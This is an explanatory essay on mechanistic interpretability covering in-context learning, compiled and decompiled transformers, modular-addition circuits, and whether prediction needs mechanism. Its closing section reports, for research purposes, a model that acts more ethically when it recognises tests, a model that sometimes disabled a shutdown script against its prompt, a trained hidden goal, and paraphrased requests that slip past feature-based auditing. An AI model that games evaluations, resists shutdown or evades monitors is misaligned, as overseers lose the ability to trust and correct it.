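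Fu and colleagues measured this progress by training a new output for each layer, which shows what one can predict from a layer but not how the layer works. They do not claim that the model runs Newton's method specifically. Another fast method matched the model in a similar way, and they mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method. Researchers have kept adding candidates. For example, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, gave constructions for logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of quantities.

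Another proposal is that transformers approximate Bayesian averaging. A Bayesian predictor considers every rule that might have produced the examples, weights each by how plausible the examples make it, and averages their predictions. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) presents a variant of attention that performs this averaging for a simple linear model and approaches standard attention as the prompt grows infinitely long.

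The Bayesian account has since made some accurate predictions. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of values that changed independently. They then scrambled the symbols so that the values were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that still assumed independence should lose 2.24 bits per symbol compared with one that knew the true source, however long the sequence, and the transformer lost 2.31. So the theory predicted the size of the model's failure on off-distribution inputs, as well as its performance on familiar ones.

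However, the Bayesian account belongs to Marr's computational level, so different mechanisms could produce the outputs it specifies. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) illustrates this with two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random sources. When there were few sources, the model learned to recognise which one had produced the sequence, but when there were many, it learned to count which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Its outputs came close to those of the appropriate Bayesian predictor in both cases, although the traced circuits were different. In a simplified model, the circuit for recognising sources could also learn to make optimal predictions for new sources, so even optimal predictions would not be enough to identify the circuit that produced them.

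### From toy tasks to language models

All these transformers were trained on sequences of the same kind of task they would later face, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that a transformer with suitable weights can run gradient descent from the claim that pretrained language models do run it. They argue that the constructions support only the first claim.

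They object that von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, whose real matrices have far fewer zeros. But only certain products of the matrices need to match, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted, and rotating the keys and queries together fills in the zeros while leaving every product unchanged. Their better objection is that the constructed layer divides by the number of examples, and nothing in the construction shows how a language model would adjust this divisor as a prompt gets longer.

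Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA-7B's behaviour when it was given examples in its prompt with its behaviour when gradient descent changed its weights using the same examples. The two procedures made different words more likely. The order of the examples mattered much more in the prompt than in gradient descent, even in versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. This is good evidence that prompting is not equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the idea that prompting performs gradient descent on a small model hidden in the activations, because nobody knows where to look for that model. Shen and colleagues tried a few plausible sets of weights and described the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

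Some later papers defend a looser equivalence. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a particular change to the weights of its neuron layer. Suppose a neuron with a weight of 2 receives 1 from the attention layer without the prompt's examples and 3 with them. The examples raise its weighted input from 2 to 6. Raising the weight to 6 would produce the same weighted input without the examples.

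As Dherin and colleagues say, the model never makes this change. They also show that as examples accumulate, the successive changes have the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way by choosing a suitable error function for each step. The result holds even for a network with random weights, so it can't show that training produced a learning algorithm. Networks could still differ in whether the error function is related to the task. Dherin and colleagues show that it is for linear attention with suitable hand-picked weights, which again shows only that such a network is possible. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) similarly relates prompts with scored examples to reinforcement learning, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

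Other researchers have looked for the mechanism directly in pretrained models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed attention heads from 12 language models and found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on heads whose output encodes the task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) reports a circuit in Gemma-2 2B that recovers at least 90% of the model's performance. In this circuit, information first passes between the examples, and the model then combines them.

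Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give the most detailed account so far of how models handle prompts like the one with "foo" and "bar". In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence (such as complaint or compliment) into the position of the label that follows it. Upper-layer heads then compare the new sentence's class with these records and copy the labels that match. When Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence in Qwen3-4B with one of the opposite class, the model's preference for the right label fell by 2.87 nats, a unit of log-probability. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats. They describe the mechanism as a lookup "with no step that resembles a gradient update".

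That description may exaggerate the contrast, since one gradient step from zero weights also adds up labels according to how well their inputs match the query. Von Oswald and colleagues had themselves suggested that induction heads, the heads that continue "ABABA" with "B", might be a special case of gradient descent. But the lookup has parts that the construction lacks, such as heads that suppress the most recent label and a gate that limits copying until some label has appeared twice. For labelling tasks of this kind, the evidence now supports the lookup much better than repeated gradient descent as an explanation of pretrained models. Gao and Gao studied only two-class tasks with up to 12 examples, so other kinds of in-context learning may work differently.

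### Programs compiled into weights

Constructing weights by hand is laborious. RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes it easier by providing operations that correspond to what a transformer can do. "Select" determines which positions each position attends to, "aggregate" combines the information from those positions, and other operations transform each position separately. To find the most frequent letter in "abac", a program can average over all positions to get each letter's frequency, which is 0.5 for "a" and 0.25 each for "b" and "c", and then output the letter with the highest value.

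*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A compiled program proves that a transformer can run the algorithm, and gives an upper limit on how many layers and heads the task requires. It does not show that training would produce the same solution. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) recounts that when Weiss and colleagues compared their programs with transformers trained on the same tasks, the attention patterns for reversing a string matched only partly.

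Compiled models are also useful for testing interpretability tools, because their true mechanism is known, so we can tell when a tool reports the wrong algorithm. A tool that passes this test may still fail on trained models, which differ from compiled ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that compiled models have all-or-nothing attention, and that they often have more layers than necessary and unusually large internal representations.

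Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead extracted programs from small transformers that had been trained normally. They first rewrote the whole model as a program, which is exact if linear steps can replace the ones that rescale activations. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter, this program had 16,201,616 lines. They then removed or simplified everything they could while keeping the program's answers the same as the model's on at least 90% of inputs. The three remaining lines count the letters much as in the "abac" example.

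On eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), a model could handle longer inputs than those in its training. The method worked for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. It failed for every model that could not handle longer inputs. This fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task.

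These programs are better evidence than compiled ones because every line derives from the trained model's own weights. The extracted programs also differed in places from what a programmer might write. Two models that checked whether brackets balance gave opening and closing brackets unequal weights and then needed more complicated rules. But success meant matching the model's outputs, and a pruned program can do that without reproducing how the model works, as Gao and colleagues' pruned circuits showed. Tests that change an intermediate value in both the program and the model would strengthen the case.

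### Proofs about every model of a kind

A construction needs only one set of weights that works, but an impossibility proof has to rule out every set. The earlier proof that threshold neurons cannot compute XOR without a hidden layer does this. A similar proof applies to in-context learning in a single linear attention layer that receives no information about position. The layer's output for the query is a sum with one term per example, so reordering the examples doesn't change the output, whatever the weights are.

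This rules out a group of candidates for any model that is sensitive to order. It also explains something about every layer of this kind, however it was trained. A construction adds a candidate without ruling out any others. It can show that a trained model's failure at a task is not due to its architecture, but a model that succeeds could still be using a different mechanism from the constructed one.

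The simple impossibility proof doesn't rule out gradient descent in language models, though, because they don't meet its assumptions. They receive information about position, and each word can draw only on earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* describes work showing that under this restriction, similar constructions perform gradient descent one example at a time, so the result can depend on the order of the examples.

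Broader results limit what whole classes of transformers can compute. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers whose numerical precision grows only slowly with input length. The proof shows that a logic that can express statements about "most" positions, as well as "all" and "some", can describe any such transformer. If the logic cannot express a task, no such transformer can perform it on inputs of every length. But many algorithms remain possible within that limit.

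A proof can also be about one trained model. Gao and Gao found that no single head in their circuit adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so an answer that leads by 1.3 nats must draw on at least seven heads. This minimum does not fully explain why the model uses dozens. When Gao and Gao amplified three of the heads to make up for removing 17 others, the model recovered only part of its preference for the right label.

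### What would connect a construction to a trained model?

For the single linear attention layer, researchers could compare the weights themselves. Large models have too many weights and too many equivalent ways of arranging them. One can still compare what different constructions would store along the way. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the published constructions and a simple lookup would hold these values after one step:

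| | Inputs | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Gradient descent | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 3 |
| Newton's method | 1 and 2, plus 0.15 and 0.3 | 2 and 4 |

Finding 1.5 and 3 in a model's activations would favour gradient descent if replacing them with the remainders from another prompt changed the final prediction as gradient descent requires. The search must not be so flexible that it could find these values in any network, as Sutter and colleagues' most powerful maps could.

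A trained model may lack part of a construction even when the complete construction works. Gao and Gao built their lookup, including the gate, by hand in a three-layer transformer, and it behaved much as designed. They then trained small transformers on a similar task. These models learned the lookup, but none of the first six developed a gate. In their training data, copying the matching label was always right, even if no label had appeared twice, so a gate would not have helped.

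Gao and Gao then changed the data so that the answer was predictable only when labels recurred. Four of five new models learned the task, and all four developed a gate. In two of them, pushing the gate's signal towards "no repeats" nearly eliminated the preference for the right label, while a random change of the same size had much less effect. The experiment supports their explanation of why pretrained language models have a gate, though training on ordinary text might produce one for other reasons.

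## When networks solve one task in different ways, what does the whole family explain?

Training one network design twice from different random starting weights usually produces two different networks, even when both learn the task. A description of the first network's circuit doesn't explain why the second also succeeds, or why a third probably would. Several explanations can fit a single fixed network, but separately trained networks may actually work differently. It is often hard to tell whether they do or whether researchers have only described them differently.

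The main test case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. A network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each from 0 to *p* − 1, and has to give the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the possible sums for *p* = 113. It memorised those sums quickly but learned to do the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. The researchers then worked out what it had learned:

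- The network places each number on a circle, representing *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* in the same way. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and the frequency *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 go round the circle.
- It adds the two angles using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
- It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest, at 1, for the right answer.

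A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With *p* = 59 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.994. Adding the scores for *k* = 17 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the other's to 0.76. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing these frequencies reduced the network to guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

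### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and reported an alternative. Adding angles requires multiplying values that depend on *a* by values that depend on *b*, which attention can do. They trained a transformer with constant attention, so that it could only add the two inputs' vectors before passing them to the neurons, and it still learned the task.

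Their explanation is that this network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the midpoint's direction. It needs only absolute values for this, which ordinary neurons compute easily, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name "pizza". The two algorithms give these scores:

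clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock with one circle, it has the following effect on the score for the right answer:

| Inputs | Right answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The centre has no direction, so the pizza formula gives every possible answer to 1 + 7 a score of 0. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

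Zhong and colleagues derived two tests from the formulas. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to either input's vector affects the scores in the same way. It should be close to 100% if the network adds the vectors, and it was 99% with constant attention and 33% with normal attention. Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b*. It was 0.17 with constant attention, which fits the pizza formula, and 0.85 with normal attention. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula explained 75%. They also trained separate networks with attention fixed at strengths between these two extremes. Those with weaker attention mostly learned the pizza, those with stronger attention mostly learned the clock, and some in between may have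 been hybrids.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the two kinds of network run different algorithms. They start from earlier findings that most neurons in the first hidden layer receive a simple sum of two waves:

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

The offsets φ and ψ determine which values of *a* and *b* excite the neuron most. If the two offsets are equal in every neuron, the formula becomes

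cos φ × (cos *wa* + cos *wb*) − sin φ × (sin *wa* + sin *wb*)

All the neurons with that frequency then depend on only two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The clock's angle sum can't appear at this stage. The researchers also found the pizza's disc of midpoints in a clock network that Zhong's team had published. They concluded that the clock is plausible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

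Their own measurements support a weaker conclusion. They trained hundreds of networks, including a type that receives the two input vectors joined end to end and learns unequal offsets. They then measured how far apart the types were on several properties, with 0 meaning no difference:

| Property compared | Constant and normal attention | Constant attention and joined inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs excite the neurons most | 0.03 | 0.20 |
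| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.35 |

On the first property, the supposed pizza and clock networks were almost the same. On gradient symmetricity, they were more than half as far apart as two types that clearly differ. A few neurons in the networks with normal attention also had a term that depends on the sum of the inputs, as the clock requires. So the networks differed in degree, and calling the ones with normal attention "clocks" seems to have been too simple.

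In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that the circuits can be very different but regard them as versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets. In a network, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a looser set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and the output layer combines these sets.

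This account predicts how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network has *m* randomly chosen frequencies and the modulus is *n*. The right answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth when *n* is 59, and 13 are enough when *n* is a million. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*. Under many training settings, they could also replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. However, the proof assumes the clock's formula for the scores, so it doesn't cover the pizza's weakness on opposite numbers. The researchers also don't know why the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors, learn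 about *n*/2 frequencies instead of a handful.

The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at this level of abstraction but different algorithms at a finer one. Accounts at both levels can be how-actually explanations, much as Bokulich's general pattern of help and competition could correctly explain tiger bush while the details remained open.

### Two readings of the same card shuffles

A second dispute concerns networks that learn to combine shuffles. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Modular addition is a simpler group, in which the operations are rotations of a circle.

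*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that networks solve every group in the same way. Each operation has representations, matrices that multiply the way the operations combine. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to Nanda's algorithm. For the five cards, two representations predicted 85% of the variation in a network's scores.

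Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. Instead, they found neurons that track where particular cards go. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place *i*, and the second moves the card in place *j* to place 1. Together they move the card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when *i* = *j*. One kind of neuron gives the five possible values of *j* the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and gives the values of *i* the same numbers with opposite signs, so the total is 0 exactly when *i* = *j*. Enough of these tests identify the combined shuffle.

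The scores also fit the matrix account, because counting the tests that an answer passes produces similar numbers. Stander and colleagues looked for predictions that only their account made. A neuron turns negative totals into 0, so it misses half of the mismatches. When they replaced this step with an absolute value, which detects all of them, the networks' errors shrank further, a result the matrix account doesn't predict.

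In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 such networks and found that every one had the properties both earlier teams had reported. That suggests the earlier teams had described similar networks in different ways. Wu's team combined the two descriptions into one account, in which the network learns a small set of vectors and has neurons for every ordered pair of them. Multiplying the vectors by any of the representation's matrices only reorders the set.

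They tested this account by using it to try to prove that the networks were accurate. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the most that the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by more than this amount in the idealised network, the real network must also get it right. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. A similar program based on Stander's account could not guarantee any level of accuracy for any of the networks.

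For about half of the networks, the new account gave no useful guarantee either. Many of these lacked neurons for some pairs or combined the vectors inconsistently, so the networks differed in ways that both earlier descriptions had missed. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network they knew the card-tracking account couldn't fit. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so passing those tests is weak evidence for that account. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an account, because the program's estimates may have been too cautious.

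### Why training keeps succeeding

Chughtai and colleagues found that the representations a network learns, and the order in which it learns them, vary with its random starting weights. They concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand others. This is the best argument for studying the whole family. The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 are part of how one network adds, but they can't explain why networks with other frequencies add equally well. Explaining that requires a property the successful networks share and a reason why their differences don't matter.

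Recent proofs supply much of this for modular addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers networks in which each neuron has three waves of the same frequency, one for *a*, one for *b*, and one for its effect on the answers. The offset of the third wave is the sum of the first two offsets. If those two offsets are random, the probability that the network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, whatever the frequencies are. Roughly, each neuron is most active when *a* and *b* are both near particular values, and it then raises the scores of answers near the sum of those values. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that constructions with square waves also work in very wide networks, so the waves need not be smooth.

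These results show that many networks would succeed, but not that training finds them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two-layer networks under an idealised version of training, almost every random start leads each neuron to a single basic representation, which for modular addition means a single frequency. The neurons also spread evenly over the frequencies and offsets, so that their combined output gives the right answer. Such results depend on the setting. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with only one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

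A shared cause can also explain which members of the family are common. Chughtai's team had noticed that networks learned one four-dimensional representation of the card shuffles much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the first requires a set of at least five vectors and the second at least ten, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Networks learn the first more often because its circuit can be smaller, but someone studying the wiring of a single network could not discover this reason.

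The weakness of explaining a whole family is that the explanation depends on which networks are included. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles by a strict test, and among deeper ones the share was about 6 to 12%. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves. Some of those may still use waves in a less tidy way, but if they don't, a property of the circular networks can't explain why they succeed. A table listing every sum would succeed too, and the more mechanisms a family includes, the less its members are likely to have in common.

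### Fluids and crab stomachs

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend explanations of this type in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a simulation in which particles hop between points on a grid and collide according to simple rules. Averaged over many particles, their motion closely matches that of real fluids, although no fluid consists of particles on a grid. Batterman and Rice argue that the simulation explains fluid flow because physicists can show that it and real fluids belong to a class of systems that behave the same way at large scales despite their different details. On their account, theoversimplified simulation doesn't explain by depicting a fluid accurately.

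Marc Lange objected in a 2015 reply that belonging to the same class is a symmetrical relation. If belonging to the same class were enough for explanation, water would explain the simulation just as well as the simulation explains water. He also argued that Batterman and Rice's account could turn into the view they reject, that a model explains its target by sharing features with it.

For neural networks, Lange's version seems sufficient. The rule that a neuron's output offset is the sum of its input offsets can hold in a trained network, and if it does, it is part of that network's actual mechanism. But Batterman and Rice are right that listing common features is not enough. To show that the particular frequencies don't matter, we have to consider networks with other frequencies, including some that nobody has trained. Merely possible mechanisms therefore contribute to the explanation by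 showing which features of the actual ones are unimportant.

Neuroscientists study the same issue under the name degeneracy, meaning that different structures can do the same job. In crabs and lobsters, a small group of nerve cells produces a regular three-part rhythm that moves part of the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different cell properties and connection strengths. Many versions with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. The average of the successful settings may not work, so averaging measurements across animals could describe a circuit that fails to produce the rhythm. It is more useful to ask which combinations of settings preserve it.

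Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, hope for similarly general explanations of neural networks. They expect a theory of training that describes coarse statistics instead of individual circuits, and they compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

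### What stays the same across runs and sizes

Language models provide some evidence that a mechanism can stay stable when its parts change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for simple tasks, including the one about Ann and Tom, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The relevant kinds of attention head appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed much the same. A description of the heads' roles would therefore have remained accurate during training, unlike a list of the specific heads.

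That study covered one family of models and a few tasks that were already well understood, so it can't show how common such stability is. A property can also recur in every run only because researchers always train networks the same way. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested this in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) by training networks to add modulo 31 with different learning rules, which determine how training errors change the weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm, but the number of neurons involved varied greatly.

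They estimated this number from the length *s* of each neuron's list of outgoing weights:

effective number of neurons = (sum of all *s*)² / (sum of all *s*²)

This measure of circuit size equals 100 if 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none. By this measure, the first hidden layer used about 154 of its 256 neurons with a standard learning rule. When the researchers changed the rule so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the figure rose to 254. Accuracy on new sums fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Circuit size changed little from one random start to another, so someone who used only the standard rule might have concluded that the task requires a concentrated circuit.

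### Where the members part ways

The common algorithm doesn't explain how these networks respond to damage. Sager and colleagues found that networks with evenly spread circuits were more robust to random deletion of neurons. Networks with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly unused. To explain why one network failed after losing certain neurons, we would need to know how the computation was distributed in that network.

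The same is true of unusual inputs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, while the normal-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The abstract algorithm describes both networks but doesn't predict either result. The pizza formula predicts that the constant-attention network will have trouble with nearly opposite numbers, but which numbers are nearly opposite depends on the circle it has kept.

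Crab circuits that produce the same rhythm can also fail differently. Lamont Tang, Eve Marder and colleagues (2012) found that the stomach rhythm kept its pattern as they warmed the circuits to about 23°C. At higher temperatures, many circuits lost the rhythm in ways that varied between animals. The features the circuits share can explain why they all work at ordinary temperatures, but explaining how one animal's rhythm broke down requires measuring that animal's cells and connections.

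## Do prediction and control require the model's own mechanism?

The cross-layer transcoder that replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table gave the right output for all 16 inputs. After the researchers posted this result on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Drori asked them to find inputs for which the lookup table and the original network give different outputs, for example by trying numbers other than 1 and −1. Drori cared about an unfaithful explanation only if it led to wrong predictions about off-distribution inputs.

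Such inputs exist for a lookup table made of ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) and three similar features with other signs. If *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, the original's first layer gives *e* = 2 and its second layer gives *i* = 2 − 1 = 1, but all four lookup features give 0. So this explanation fails both Drori's standard and the researchers' own.

The researchers replied that an explanation can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Two networks might multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Their answers would match even on unfamiliar numbers, but a description of how one network multiplies would be wrong about the other. The researchers held that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solves a task, so matching the model's outputs everywhere would not be enough.

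### Three ways to match an adding machine

Suppose researchers have tested a network on all 5,050 pairs of whole numbers that add up to less than 100, and it was always right. It might have memorised a table of the answers. It might add in columns and carry the 1, or it might start from the first number and count up by the second. To add 38 and 47 in columns, the network gets 15 from the last digits, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 3 + 4 + 1 to get 8. The three methods compare as follows:

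| | 38 + 47 | 150 + 7 | 38 + 47 with any carry set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 85 | no entry | 85 |
| Counting up | 85 | 157 | 85 |
| Adding in columns | 85 | 157 | 75 |

If the network adds in columns, the lookup table matches it only on the tested sums. Counting up matches it on every sum, which is all that Drori's standard requires. But counting up has no carry, so it can't predict what happens when someone edits the network's carry. Only a description of column addition also matches the network when its internals are changed.

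Someone who will never edit the network might reasonably be satisfied with the counting explanation, but they can't test every sum, so they would need some reason to expect right answers on the untested ones. A good reason would be that the network repeats the same steps for each column, however many columns there are. The mechanism can therefore be the best evidence that predictions will hold, even for someone who only wants predictions. How often this matters in practice is an empirical question.

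### Steering and auditing with partial explanations

In late 2025 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team recommends starting from a concrete safety goal, measuring progress on a "proxy task" that researchers can test on current models, and trying the simplest methods first. Progress on full reverse engineering, including the team's own, had disappointed it. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and self-repair kept interventions from giving clean results. The team does not call full reverse engineering useless, but it wants to judge that work by its results on tasks as well. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, similarly argues that researchers should judge insights by the decisions and interventions they make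 possible.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers can do useful safety work without a complete explanation. Its main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8%. The team made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better.

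That seems right, but the result still depends on a claim about what the vector does. If subtracting it had simply made the model worse at ethical judgement, the rate would also have risen, and the 8% would be weak evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 behaves outside tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the hard part of such work is showing that the change isn't a side effect of the intervention. Subtracting random vectors of the same length can help rule out general damage, but not the possibility that the vector weakens both the recognition of tests and some unrelated source of caution. So Lindsey's team didn't need a detailed account of the mechanism, but its claim about what the vector does had to be true.

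In another case, researchers could choose between two explanations of a model's behaviour without looking inside it, because the explanations predicted different outputs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A strong drive to stay running should have produced some resistance even after this clarification, so the result is good evidence against one.

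Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. Sparse autoencoders were useful for this, although nobody had a full account of the model. They were less useful in a test by Google DeepMind. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' readable features would work better than ordinary probes on inputs unlike the training data, but this was mostly false.

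Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate how a readable substitute could mislead an auditor. A request about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that topic. After a slight paraphrase, the dominant features concerned workplace culture, and an auditor who read only the features would have let the request through. Across five model families, they compared the 20 most active features before and after such changes. They measured overlap as the number of features shared by the two lists divided by the number of different features across both, so 14 shared features give 14/26, or 0.54. When an attack replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of substitute. Rewriting the whole sentence reduced it to between 0.13 and 0.54.

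The substitutes may not be the only cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. Still, an auditor who had checked the features only on ordinary text would have overestimated their reliability.

A proxy task can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every strategic lie. The team recommends continually asking how the proxy might diverge from the real goal and testing on different inputs. That helps, though it's easier with some idea of what the detector responds to. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more generally that success on a chosen metric can displace the attempt to understand the model.

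### Do causes predict better than correlations?

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that predicting a model's behaviour doesn't require knowing its mechanism. In one of the paper's two tasks, models had to recognise balanced brackets. A model can do this by tracking how the brackets nest or by checking that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers for ")(", which has one of each in the wrong order, so it may only be possible to tell which rule a model has learned by testing it on new inputs.

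In a large group of such models, those with attention heads that tracked violations of the nesting rule on familiar strings also tended to apply that rule to new ones. Yet interventions suggested that these attention patterns suppressed the behaviour they predicted. The patterns were therefore useful for prediction, though they apparently didn't cause the behaviour. The paper accepts this and explicitly treats an interpretation as good enough if it allows such predictions.

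A measure that predicts behaviour only through correlation must first be calibrated. Here, calibration required many models trained on the same task, and the correlation might not hold for a different design or training set. Developers of a large language model usually have only a few comparable models to calibrate it on.

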